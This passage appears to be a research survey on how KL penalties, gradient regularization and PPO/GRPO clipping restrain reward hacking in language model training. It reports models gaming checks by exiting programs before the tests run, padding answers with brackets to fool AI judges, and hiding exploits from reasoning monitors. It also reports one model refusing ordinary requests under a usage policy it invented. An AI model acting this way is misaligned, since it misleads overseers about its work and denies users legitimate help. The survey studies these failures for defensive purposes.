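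The results depended on the loss function and model size. IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed difference between the log-ratios instead of an ever larger one, stayed closer to the reference policy at the same β. With IPO, the largest model showed little or no overoptimization, while the smallest model's performance still declined. The experiment used GPT-4's judgments as the true reward, so it could not have detected exploitation of a preference found in both those judgments and the dataset.

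Rafailov and colleagues also explain how DPO can favor answers that no one rated. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the dataset contains two contradictory comparisons, with the first answer beating the second in one and losing to it in the other. The loss is lowest whenever the first two answers have equal log-ratios. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them meets this condition, but so does one that gives almost all of its probability to the third. Ordinary RLHF would sample the third answer and score it, though perhaps wrongly. Because DPO does neither, β can't be read as a limit on how far the policy moves toward unseen answers.

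### A penalty that grows faster

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence grows too slowly to protect against errors in a learned reward. If an exploit makes up 1 in 10,000 of the reference policy's responses, then a dataset of 100,000 responses contains about ten examples of it, and the reward model's score for it is little better than a guess. The KL divergence of a policy that always exploits is only 9.2 nats. The chi-squared divergence,

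$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac12\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1\right)^2,$$

is about 5,000. It grows in proportion to how rare the exploit was, and so to how little data the reward model had about it.

Their method adds this divergence to the KL penalty. In DPO, this is a one-line change that replaces each log-ratio $\ln z$ with $z+\ln z$. With the KL penalty alone, a response can become up to about $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. With the combined penalty, the limit is roughly $1+R/\beta$. The table shows both ideal solutions for the exploit that starts at a probability of 1 in 10,000 and scores 1 more than an honest answer.

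| β | Exploit share, KL penalty | Exploit share, KL plus chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 0.09% |
| 0.02 | nearly 100% | 0.5% |
| 0.001 | nearly 100% | 10% |

A poor choice of β does much less damage with the combined penalty. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, their method does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well. They give an example in which no value of β lets DPO match this. The proof assumes that human choices follow the standard model and that the network can represent the ideal solution. The best β also depends on quantities that developers don't know in advance.

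The guarantee covers errors that come from too little data. If labelers consistently prefer flattery, more data will only teach the reward model to reward flattery more confidently. A loophole in a set of unit tests doesn't come from too little data either. In these cases, the cap on growth would still slow the spread of a rare exploit, but it would slow a rare correct solution just as much. When the two earn equal rewards, the combined penalty preserves their ratio, as the KL penalty does.

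A chi-squared penalty is hard to use on long responses because the chi-squared divergence is always at least $(e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}-1)/2$. If harmless changes in style add up to a KL divergence of 10 nats over a long response, a KL penalty with a β of 0.02 subtracts 0.2 from the reward. The chi-squared divergence is then at least 11,000, so a chi-squared penalty with the same β subtracts at least 220. This penalty on whole responses would block almost any change to a long chain of reasoning, and developers would have to lower β until rare exploits again gained more reward than the penalty removed.

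## What happened when the KL penalty was varied

The closed-form solution predicts that a small β will barely restrain a well-rewarded exploit and that a large β will block useful changes as well as the exploit. Researchers have repeated training runs with different KL weights, and their results range from a penalty that kept a model from failing almost completely to one that made exploitation more common.

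### Learned reward models

In 2022, Gao and colleagues repeated their PPO experiment with several KL weights. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same for every weight. The penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, so the researchers compared its effect to early stopping. The penalty also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, and they left it out of all their other experiments.

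Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they had mostly used default settings for PPO. PPO also limits how far the model moves from the sampling policy, which slows the growth of the KL divergence from the starting model even without a KL penalty. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and they could not explain why.

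A run with neither a penalty nor a stopping rule can leave a model much worse than it was before training. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, and had a larger model compare its summaries with human ones. Before reinforcement learning, the model won 25.6% of the comparisons. With a KL penalty it won 40.2% and ended 9.2 nats from the reference policy. Without one it won 7.2% and ended 192.6 nats away. Because this compares only the final models, it doesn't show that the penalty was needed. If Gao and colleagues' curve applies here, the run without a penalty produced a much better model earlier in training, and stopping at that point might have worked as well.

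Xu and colleagues focused mainly on changing the reward model. They fine-tuned it to keep predicting the human choices in the dataset while giving low scores, relative to a reference policy's answers, to the answers that best-of-64 sampling picked as highest-scoring. If an answer scores well only because of an error, the reward model can lower its score with little harm to its predictions of the human choices. With this pessimistic reward model, the policy won 40.8% of comparisons without a KL penalty and 36.0% with one.

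The difference between win rates of 40.8% and 40.2% is too small to show that pessimism works better than a penalty. But the policy that won 40.8% was 114 nats from its reference, so a large KL divergence isn't harmful in itself, though it becomes harmful when the policy reaches responses that the reward model overrates.

The best evidence that a penalty can do more than early stopping comes from Ackermann and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5 models to follow general instructions, using a reward model trained on the preferences of GPT-4.1 Nano, which also judged the results. All the runs used early stopping based on the win rate, but the penalty still helped. The 3-billion-parameter model started with a win rate of 26.3% and reached 52.8% with a penalty and 44.2% without one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 27.6% with a penalty and 21.7% without.

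The comparison somewhat favors the penalty. The researchers tried two to five KL weights for each model and reported the best, which gave the penalized runs more chances to do well by luck. They also made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, clipping may have indirectly restrained the policy already, so an explicit penalty would have added less.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) varied the KL weight, β, when training a policy to summarize Reddit posts. They found that a higher β kept the policy closer to its reference but reduced exploration. Their alternative gives less weight to responses whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the reward model's final layer. In most settings, it achieved a higher gold win rate than the comparison methods.

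### AI judges

Ackermann and colleagues also trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the judge. The judge saw the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. The researchers measured true accuracy separately on test problems. They repeated the experiment with a program checking the answers instead of the judge, so the table also shows what the penalty does when the score is harder to exploit.

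| Training | 0.5B model, AI judge | 1.5B model, AI judge | 0.5B model, program | 1.5B model, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization, no KL penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. Some responses contained excessive brackets and new HTML tags, which wrongly raised the judge's scores. The larger model's accuracy was 1.9% without the penalty and 55.5% with it. The smaller model gained 3.5 points with the penalty, which is about as large as the variation between seeds, so the penalty made little or no difference to it.

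The closed-form solution may explain this. When a correct answer and a successful trick both earn the judge's top score, a KL penalty tends to preserve the ratio of their probabilities under the reference policy. The larger model solved 37.5% of the problems before training, so correct answers were much more likely than tricks at the start. The smaller model solved only 3%, so the penalty had few correct answers to preserve. Two models aren't enough to confirm this explanation, and the larger one was run only once per setting.

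The penalty was too weak to block tricks on problems that the model couldn't solve. The judge's score was worth up to 2 points of reward, so at a β of 0.05 even a correctly implemented penalty would let the odds of a trick grow by a factor of up to $e^{40}$. Accuracy might therefore have fallen in a longer run.

A larger experiment found no benefit from the KL penalty. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, which ran from 0 to 9. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on general instructions against a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning first, using KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Measured by the gold judge's scores, all five policies exploited the smaller judge to a similar degree.

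Even the largest of these weights was small compared with the rewards. With GRPO's scaling, a β of 0.1 subtracts about 0.1 points per nat if scores within a group have a standard deviation of one point. A trick that adds three points then increases the net reward as long as it adds less than 30 nats of KL divergence. The tasks were also open-ended, so a trick could score higher than an honest answer, and the penalty would then no longer keep the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model.

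The sweep doesn't support fine comparisons between KL penalty weights. According to the paper's text, policies with weights above 0.01 earned high scores from the judge used in training. A stronger penalty should make high scores harder to reach, so the inequality may be reversed.

In the same study, the gold judge itself was exploitable. Trained with a judge that reasons before scoring and no KL penalty, Llama learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that banned them, and add a note praising its own refusal. Asked for an essay on successful habits, it replied that the rules prohibited writing essays. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave such responses high scores. On a creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the trained Llama beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues varied the KL penalty only with the non-reasoning judge. If they had also varied it with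 the reasoning judge, a KL weight that stopped the refusals would have lowered the gold score and appeared to make the model worse.

### Loopholes in code and regulations

The UK AI Security Institute varied the KL penalty in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). The researchers gave four open models programming problems whose tests had three known loopholes. One was to end the program early with a success code, so that the tests never ran. The instructions described the loopholes and told the models not to use them. The researchers trained each model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, at KL penalty coefficients (β) of 0, 0.005 and 0.02.

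All four models learned to exploit the tests at most of these values. A further sweep on Olmo 32B added a β of 0.1 and several ways of describing the loopholes, and the model learned to exploit faster at lower β. In one Olmo 32B run, the model learned the exploit and then lost it. This is weak evidence that the penalty set a limit, because in several long runs the reward collapsed to nearly zero and the model later relearned the exploit more robustly.

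These weights were probably too small to limit exploitation. With pass-or-fail rewards and advantages scaled as in GRPO, the objective rises by about 3.1 as the pass rate goes from zero to 100%. Even if an exploit starts at one in a million responses, using it every time adds only 13.8 nats of KL divergence, for a penalty of 0.28 at a β of 0.02 and 1.4 at a β of 0.1. The starting rate may have been much higher because the instructions described the exploits. The researchers had also removed problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try, so the models had fewer legitimate ways to earn the reward.

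Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, found a similar delay in tasks based on regulations. They built 72 simulated environments with written rules, including some real regulations as they stood before lawmakers closed known loopholes. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model proposed strategies and was rewarded based on how they performed in simulation. Without being told to look for loopholes, it rediscovered 61% of the historical ones. A KL penalty changed this only marginally, and the researchers concluded that regularization "only slows exploration without suppressing it".

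Whenever the model found a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it to the prompt, so the model had to keep finding new ones. The main measure was how many known loopholes it found over the run, not how often it exploited them. That count doesn't show whether a penalty could have kept the model from using one particular loophole in most of its responses.

### Exploits that the reasoning doesn't mention

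Golechha and colleagues noticed that a model sometimes worked on an honest algorithm in its written reasoning and then submitted code that used an exploit. When the code used an exploit, they had a monitor check whether the reasoning mentioned one. They compared a run without a KL penalty to one with a β of 0.02 for both Olmo 7B and Olmo 32B. The penalized runs had more exploits that the reasoning didn't mention. The two 7B runs exploited the tests at similar rates. The instructions for both 7B runs had stressed that the reasoning must match the output.

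The researchers explicitly decline to claim that the penalty caused this, because they made only these two comparisons and did not repeat them with more seeds. Their write-up is also slightly inconsistent, since it calls the 7B run with the higher penalty "better", while the caption for the same runs reports substantially more unfaithful reasoning.

They suggest that the model may have memorized the exploit and no longer needed to reason about it. Another possible explanation is that the penalty also applies to the reasoning. The reference policy usually reasons about how to solve the problem, so a policy could keep its KL divergence low by leaving the reasoning unchanged and altering only a few tokens of code. But reasoning that mentions an exploit also makes the exploiting code more likely under the reference policy, so mentioning it could raise or lower the total divergence. Applying the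 penalty only to the code in some runs would help separate these explanations.

If the effect is real, a weak penalty could make a pipeline less safe overall. Developers often use monitors that read a model's reasoning, and these monitors would miss more exploits while the exploitation rate stayed about the same.

### The cost when the score is mostly right

When a program checked the maths answers, the 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 52.1% accuracy without the KL penalty and 44.2% with it, averaged over three seeds. The penalty lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by only half a percentage point. The smaller model had started at 3.0% accuracy and so had to change much more. Ackermann and colleagues had taken the penalty weight, β = 0.05, from their work with reward models without tuning it for maths, so a smaller weight might have reduced accuracy less.

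This score was also flawed, because it gave up to 3 points for following the required format but only up to 2 for a correct answer. Without regularization, the smaller model focused too much on the format. The KL penalty did not lead to more correct answers, whereas gradient regularization raised accuracy to 56.2% with slightly worse formatting.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, a KL penalty made exploitation more common. The experiment used a transformer with 101,706 parameters and 64 multiplication problems, a setup small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training without a penalty reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong from about 13% to 2.5%.

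This happened because the model uses the same weights for every problem. Suppose the checker accepts 37 as the answer to one problem and rejects it for the other 63 problems. Whenever the model answers 37 to one of those 63, training makes that answer less likely, and some of this effect carries over to the problem where 37 earns a reward. A β of 0.3 returned the share of wrong answers to its starting level, but it also lowered accuracy by nearly 16 points, probably mostly on hard problems. At this β, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by only 28, so a correct answer that starts at a probability of 1% reaches just 22%.

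The result can reverse when the same wrong answer is accepted on every problem. Training with sampled GRPO and no penalty then increased the share of accepted answers that were wrong by 66 percentage points, because no problem lowered the wrong answer's probability. A KL penalty should help in that case, since it keeps the model closer to its starting mix of right and wrong answers. Whether that mix is better than the one training would produce without the penalty depends on the exploit.

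### Gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with one on the size of the gradient. Suppose a judge gives a wrong answer 5 points when it contains a certain pattern of brackets, but 1 point if a single bracket is missing. The two responses are almost equally bad, so most of the difference in score must be error. If true quality changes gradually between similar responses, sharp peaks in the proxy reward are likely to be errors, and an optimizer that avoids them will spend more time where the score is accurate.

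At a sharp peak, a small change in the weights can cause a large drop in reward. The slopes around the peak are steep, so the gradient is large on the way up. Gradient regularization discourages the optimizer from entering such regions. If $L$ is the ordinary loss, which falls as the proxy reward rises, the method minimizes

$$L(\theta)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2,$$

where γ sets the strength of the regularization. An exact calculation would need second derivatives, so the researchers approximate it with two ordinary gradients:

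$$g=\nabla L(\theta),\qquad g'=\nabla L(\theta+\varepsilon g),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\Big[g+\frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g'-g)\Big].$$

The code computes the gradient $g$, shifts the weights slightly along it, computes a second gradient $g'$ on the same responses, and restores the weights before making the update. If the gradient has hardly changed, the region is nearly flat and the update is almost the same as usual. The size of the trial shift, ε, is 0.001 in these experiments and is unrelated to the clipping range.

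Gradient regularization adds little computation because generating responses takes most of the time. In one maths experiment, generation took 7.4 seconds per step, while the weight update took 0.15 seconds with gradient regularization and 0.06 seconds without it. Gradient regularization also doesn't need a reference policy in memory.

Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in all four maths comparisons and at all three model sizes on general instructions, where the largest model's win rate rose from 52.8% to 59.2%. The maths comparison was not entirely fair to the KL penalty, because the gradient-regularized runs used a learning rate of 5e-6, compared with 3e-6 for the penalized runs, and the researchers tried only one KL weight. Tuning may explain some of the difference between the KL penalty's 55.5% and gradient regularization's 67.8%.

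The theory behind gradient regularization assumes continuous actions, while language models output discrete tokens. It also doesn't cover flat errors, where a wrong response scores well across a wide region, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could steer the policy toward them. A function that disables every test may be an exploit of this kind, because it earns full reward whatever the rest of the program looks like. Their experiments on language model judges and reward models don't show whether gradient regularization would help against it.

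### Measured effects of reference resets

Periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one weakens the KL penalty in theory, but it improved true reward in most of Ackermann and colleagues' summarization experiments. They replaced the reference policy every 200 steps and used a gold reward model to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries.

| Model | Win rate, fixed reference | Win rate, reference resets |
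|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The closed-form solution predicts only part of this result. It implies that a β of 0.3 should act like 0.06 after five rounds, and after 1,200 steps the proxy reward was about the same as in a run with a fixed reference and a β of 0.06. But the gold score was much higher with resets. When the researchers instead kept the original reference and lowered β on a matching schedule, the results were better than with a constant β but not as good as with resets.

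Ackermann and colleagues think that resets indirectly regularize the gradient. After each reset, the gradient grew suddenly as the policy moved, then shrank as the reward levelled off. The reward model's error on the policy's own responses shrank with it. The next round therefore started from a region where the score was more accurate. This would also explain why longer rounds worked better.

Resets were less reliable on general instructions. The researchers repeated the whole process three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training a new reward model each time. Compared with a fixed reference, resets changed the win rate by −2.8, −0.5 and +3.9 percentage points. For the 3-billion-parameter model, resets lowered the win rate from 52.8% to 49.2%.

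### Why the results differ

The table classifies the penalty's effect on exploitation in each experiment.

| Study and task | KL weights | Effect of the penalty | Type of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, reward model | several | policy settles closer to its start; same gold score at equal KL | bounding, but early stopping does the same |
| Xu and colleagues, ordinary reward model | with and without | final win rate 40.2% instead of 7.2% | bounding or delaying; no comparison with early stopping |
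| Ackermann and colleagues, AI judge, 1.5B model | 0 and 0.05 | accuracy 55.5% instead of 1.9% | bounding or delaying |
| Ackermann and colleagues, AI judge, 0.5B model | 0 and 0.05 | no clear difference | incidental |
| Liu and colleagues, AI judge, 8B model | 0 to 0.1 | similar exploitation | incidental |
| Golechha and colleagues, coding tests | 0 to 0.02; one model to 0.1 | slower exploitation | delaying |
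| Liu and colleagues, simulated regulations | – | slightly slower search | delaying |
| *Wrong the Same Way*, each wrong answer accepted once | up to 0.3 | exploitation stays at its starting rate | bounding, but at a higher level than without a penalty |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how much reward an exploit earns compared with an honest response, and how often the model succeeds honestly at the start. Both factors probably favoured the penalty in the case of the 1.5-billion-parameter maths model. The coding experiment made honest success rarer by removing easier problems and made exploits easier to find by describing them.

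*Wrong the Same Way* suggests that the number of prompts on which the same exploit works also matters. Editing a test file works on every coding problem, so training keeps reinforcing it. Exploiting an error in one problem's tests usually helps only on that problem, and training on the others can push the model away from it. The paper presents this as a hypothesis because nobody has measured it in the larger studies.

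Run length and the choice of checkpoint matter too. Xu and colleagues compared final models, which makes the unpenalized run look as bad as possible. Ackermann and colleagues stopped their instruction-following runs early, and they decided when to stop using the same judge that measured the final win rate. Developers who can't measure true reward as directly would probably choose worse checkpoints, so a penalty might help them more.

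The coding experiments also used small KL weights (β), with Golechha and colleagues going no higher than 0.1. If the penalty's gradient is correct and only the exploit earns a reward under GRPO, full exploitation stops being worthwhile at a β of about 0.23 for an exploit that initially appears in one in a million responses, and at about 0.64 for one that appears in 1%. A larger weight might have limited exploitation in their runs, but it would also have made rare correct solutions harder to learn.

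## What clipping in PPO and GRPO restrains

Many pipelines that dropped the KL penalty kept clipping, so clipping is often the only term left in the objective that limits how far the policy moves. It limits movement from the sampling policy, the copy of the model that generated the current batch. How much it can restrain an exploit depends mainly on how many batches are in the run and how probable the exploit's tokens already are.

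### The clipped objective, case by case

For a single token, the optimizer raises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the sampling policy, and $A$ is the advantage of the response that contains it. The table works through this for a clipping range ε of 0.2.

| Advantage | Ratio ρ | ρA | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Effect on the token |
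|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | pushed up |
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | pushed up |
| −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | pushed down |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | pushed down |

In the two rows with no effect, the objective is constant, at 1.2 or −0.8. A small change in the weights doesn't alter it, so the token's gradient is zero.

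The upper limit applies to the tokens of an exploit that passes its tests, because its advantage is positive, and the lower limit applies to the tokens of failed attempts, which have negative advantages. Both limits affect how fast an exploit spreads. Probabilities sum to 1, so when the exploit is the only success on a prompt, making the failures less likely also makes the exploit more likely.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) introduced clipping so that the optimizer could make several passes over the same batch. Without a limit, repeated passes often led to updates large enough to ruin the policy. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the average score was −0.39 with no limit, 0.82 with a clipping range of 0.2, and 0.74 with the best KL penalty toward the sampling policy. The simulator's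 score was the only measure of success, so these results support clipping as a way to keep training stable but can't show whether it restrains proxy exploitation.

### A limit that restarts with every batch

Each new batch comes from a new sampling policy, so the ratio starts again from 1. If a token's probability rises by a factor of 1.2 in every batch, it goes from 1 in 10,000 to more than one half in 47 batches, because $1.2^{47}$ is about 5,300. With the upper clipping range of 0.28 that many recent recipes use, it takes 35 batches.

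| Starting probability | Batches to pass 50%, upper range 0.2 | Batches to pass 50%, upper range 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 72 | 54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 47 | 35 |
| 1 in 100 | 22 | 16 |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 7 |

The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model trained for 1,400 steps. If each step used a fresh batch, even the slowest case in the table would finish within the first 6% of the run.

Clipping also works on one token at a time, while an exploit is usually a sequence of tokens. The probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the ratios multiply too. Suppose an exploit depends on three unlikely choices in a row, each with a probability of 4.6%, so its overall probability is about 1 in 10,000. If each token's probability rises by a factor of 1.2 per batch, the exploit's probability passes one half in 16 batches, compared with 47 for a single-token exploit that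 starts at the same overall probability.

For longer sequences, clipping puts practically no limit on how much the probability of the whole response can change. Ratios of 1.2 on each of 100 tokens multiply to about 83 million, so a 100-token response with a probability of 1 in 100 million could reach 83% within a single batch without any of its tokens crossing the limit. This doesn't happen in practice because real updates are far too small, not because of clipping.

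### Why the ratio can pass the limit

Clipping sets a token's gradient to zero once its probability ratio has moved too far, but it doesn't cap the ratio. Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, measured ratios while PPO trained a simulated four-legged robot. With a clipping range of 0.1, ratios should have stayed between 0.9 and 1.1, but they ranged from 0.007 to 4.48, even though the learning rate was decaying. With more passes over each batch, they grew without bound.

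Token probabilities can move past the clipping limit in two ways. A single update can overshoot it, and because all tokens share the same weights, an update meant for one token also moves others, including those whose own gradient is zero. Clipping does not then bring these tokens back within the limit. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a smooth penalty instead, under which the gradient shrinks to zero at the limit and reverses beyond it.

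Sun and colleagues replaced clipping with early stopping policy optimization (ESPO), which computes the average of $|\rho-1|$ over the samples after each pass and moves on to new data when the average exceeds a threshold. ESPO outperformed PPO on many simulated control tasks. But like clipping, it measures change from the sampling policy, so it has the same weakness against an exploit that grows a little in every batch.

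Clipping never acts in pipelines that make one update per batch, such as DeepSeekMath's, because the ratio is still 1 at the first update. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used 16 updates per batch, so clipping could act in the last 15.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) documents an exception in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The software that generates responses and the software that trains on them can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, and the ratio between those probabilities varies most for rare tokens. If the code divides by the generating software's probability, some ratios will be outside the clipping range before training has changed the weights, but all the ratios start at 1 if the code first recomputes the probabilities with the training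 software. Anyone judging a pipeline therefore needs to know which probability is in the denominator as well as how many updates each batch receives.

The most direct check is the share of tokens that clipping affects. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), this share is usually below 1% in GRPO training. In the paper's runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it never exceeded 0.2% and averaged about 0.1%, or roughly four tokens in a response of 4,096. A share of zero would prove that clipping is irrelevant, but a low share doesn't, because an exploit may depend on a handful of tokens.

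### Rare tokens and common tokens

A limit on the ratio restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. With a range of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to 1.2% before its upward push stops. Any token above 83% has no effective upper limit, because its limit would be over 100%. For a token at 90%, it would be 108%. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BandPO*, calculate that a token at 8% may gain only 1.6 percentage points per batch, and that allowing it to gain 40 would require an upper range of about 5. For a token at 80%, that range would permit a rise of 400 percentage points when only 20 are available.

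Qi and colleagues argue that, for stability, clipping restrains unlikely tokens too much and likely tokens too little. A token that rises from 0.01% to 1% has a ratio of 100, far outside any normal clipping range, although less than one percentage point of probability has moved. A token that falls from 99% to 80% has a ratio of 0.81 and stays within the range, although 19 percentage points have moved to other tokens. Consistent with this, the DAPO team found that the tokens held back by the upper limit had an average probability below 20%, and in Qi and colleagues' baseline run the clipped tokens were typically below 15%.

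The DAPO team widened the upper clipping range to 0.28, a change they called Clip-Higher. They wanted to let unlikely tokens gain more probability because their policy was settling on nearly identical responses too early. They didn't widen the lower range because they expected that to push the probabilities of the same tokens toward zero.

### Whether Clip-Higher speeds up rare exploits

Exploits usually start out rare, so ordinary clipping seems to slow them, and Clip-Higher seems to remove that restraint. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) describes the intended benefit of the wider range as allowing a large update to reinforce a rare successful output, such as a bug fix that passes all the tests. The formula contains only the advantage and the ratio, so it treats an output the same way if it passes by disabling the tests.

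This is an inference, because none of these papers planted a loophole in a language model's training tasks and varied the clipping range. There are also reasons to think the effect is modest.

By the arithmetic above, raising the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 shortens the exploit's rise by about a quarter but doesn't change the level it reaches. The arithmetic assumes that the exploit grows as fast as clipping allows, which it often can't. An exploit that starts at 1 in 10,000 is missing from most batches of 1,024 responses, and those batches don't reinforce it directly. At that stage, the shortage of samples holds the exploit back more than clipping does. Once the exploit is common, its tokens are too probable for the upper limit to matter. Between these stages, the upper limit could be the main restraint.

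Qi and colleagues tested something close to this on maths problems. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with Clip-Higher, then removed the clipping limits for tokens that had a probability below 10% under the sampling policy. Removing only the upper limit kept the model's outputs varied but didn't significantly speed up training. Removing only the lower limit made early learning much faster, but the reward later fell as the outputs became less varied. Removing both worked best. The lack of a significant speedup from removing the upper limit suggests that it isn't the main restraint on rare rewarded behavior. However, Clip-Higher had already raised that limit in the baseline, and the rare tokens in a correct proof or calculation may not behave like those that begin an exploit.

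In another experiment, they looked for the updates that make training collapse. They took an unstable method with no clipping and blocked only updates to tokens that came from responses with a negative advantage and had already lost more than 50 percentage points of probability. Blocking these updates, which made up at most 0.5% of the total, was enough to stabilize training. Tokens from successful responses had no limit. A developer can therefore have stable training and a smooth reward curve without any restraint on how fast a successful exploit grows.

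Some newer methods loosen the limit on rare tokens far more than Clip-Higher does. Qi and colleagues' method, DPPO, replaces the limit on the ratio with one on the change in the whole distribution, which it usually approximates by the change in the token's own probability. With a threshold of 0.2 and large enough updates, a token at 1 in 10,000 could rise to 20% in the first batch, 40% in the second and 60% in the third. It would pass one half in three batches, instead of the 47 needed under a clipping range of 0.2. The threshold changes little for common tokens. A token at 90% could fall to 70% in one batch, compared with 72% under the same clipping range.

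They also used DPPO with a learned reward model to train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In both experiments, the reward rose substantially faster than with GRPO and ended higher. These are the closest available tests of how looser limits on rare tokens affect exploitation of a flawed score, but they can't settle the question, because a faster rise in proxy reward could come from better answers, exploitation or both. The trained Qwen3 model won about 80% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a different judge, so much of the gain was probably real unless the judge and the reward model share a weakness. A plot of true reward against proxy reward for both methods would have been more informative.

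### Training on random rewards

Clipping changes a model's behavior even when the reward carries no information. Researchers have shown this by replacing the score with a coin flip. No response then earns more than another on average, so the model has nothing to learn or exploit, and any consistent change in its behavior must come from the algorithm.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the upper limit reduces variety in the policy's outputs and the lower limit increases it. With random rewards and no clipping, updates that raise and lower a token's probability cancel out over time. Rare tokens reach the upper limit most easily, and it then removes some of the increases but none of the decreases. These tokens become rarer still, and the policy concentrates on tokens that were already likely.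 The lower limit preserves variety by removing decreases for tokens whose probability has fallen too far. When both ranges are 0.2, the upper limit has the stronger effect and variety declines. The result depends on pretrained language models putting most of their probability on a few tokens at each point. Plain policy-gradient training without ratios avoids the bias, but is usually less stable and needs more samples.

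Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When the model was trained on random rewards, its outputs became steadily less varied with clipping and more varied without it. They estimated that the part of the training signal that clipping removed was at least 17 times smaller than the signal itself, so a small bias, repeated over many steps, had a visible effect.

This bias could hinder or help an exploit. While the exploit is rare, the upper limit restrains it, as it does every rare behavior, including a rare correct solution. If the exploit becomes the model's usual response, the bias favors it and makes alternatives harder to recover. Nobody has measured this second effect with an exploit, but it would matter to a developer who closes a loophole halfway through a run and expects honest solutions to return.

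The same experiments show why developers keep clipping. One run trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on random rewards without clipping. The model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Its accuracy on a maths benchmark rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its performance dropped sharply.

Most training code also uses gradient-norm clipping to guard against exploding gradients. It is easy to confuse with the clipping in PPO and GRPO because both often appear in configuration files as "clip". Gradient-norm clipping computes the length of the gradient across all weights and, if the length exceeds a threshold, scales the whole gradient down to that threshold. With a threshold of 1 and a gradient of length 5, every component shrinks to a fifth. This works even with one update per batch, and it involves neither the sampling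 policy nor the reference policy. Because the gradient keeps its direction, the push toward an exploit and the push toward honest solutions shrink by the same factor in that update, which can slow the learning of both.

### A clipping fault in image generation

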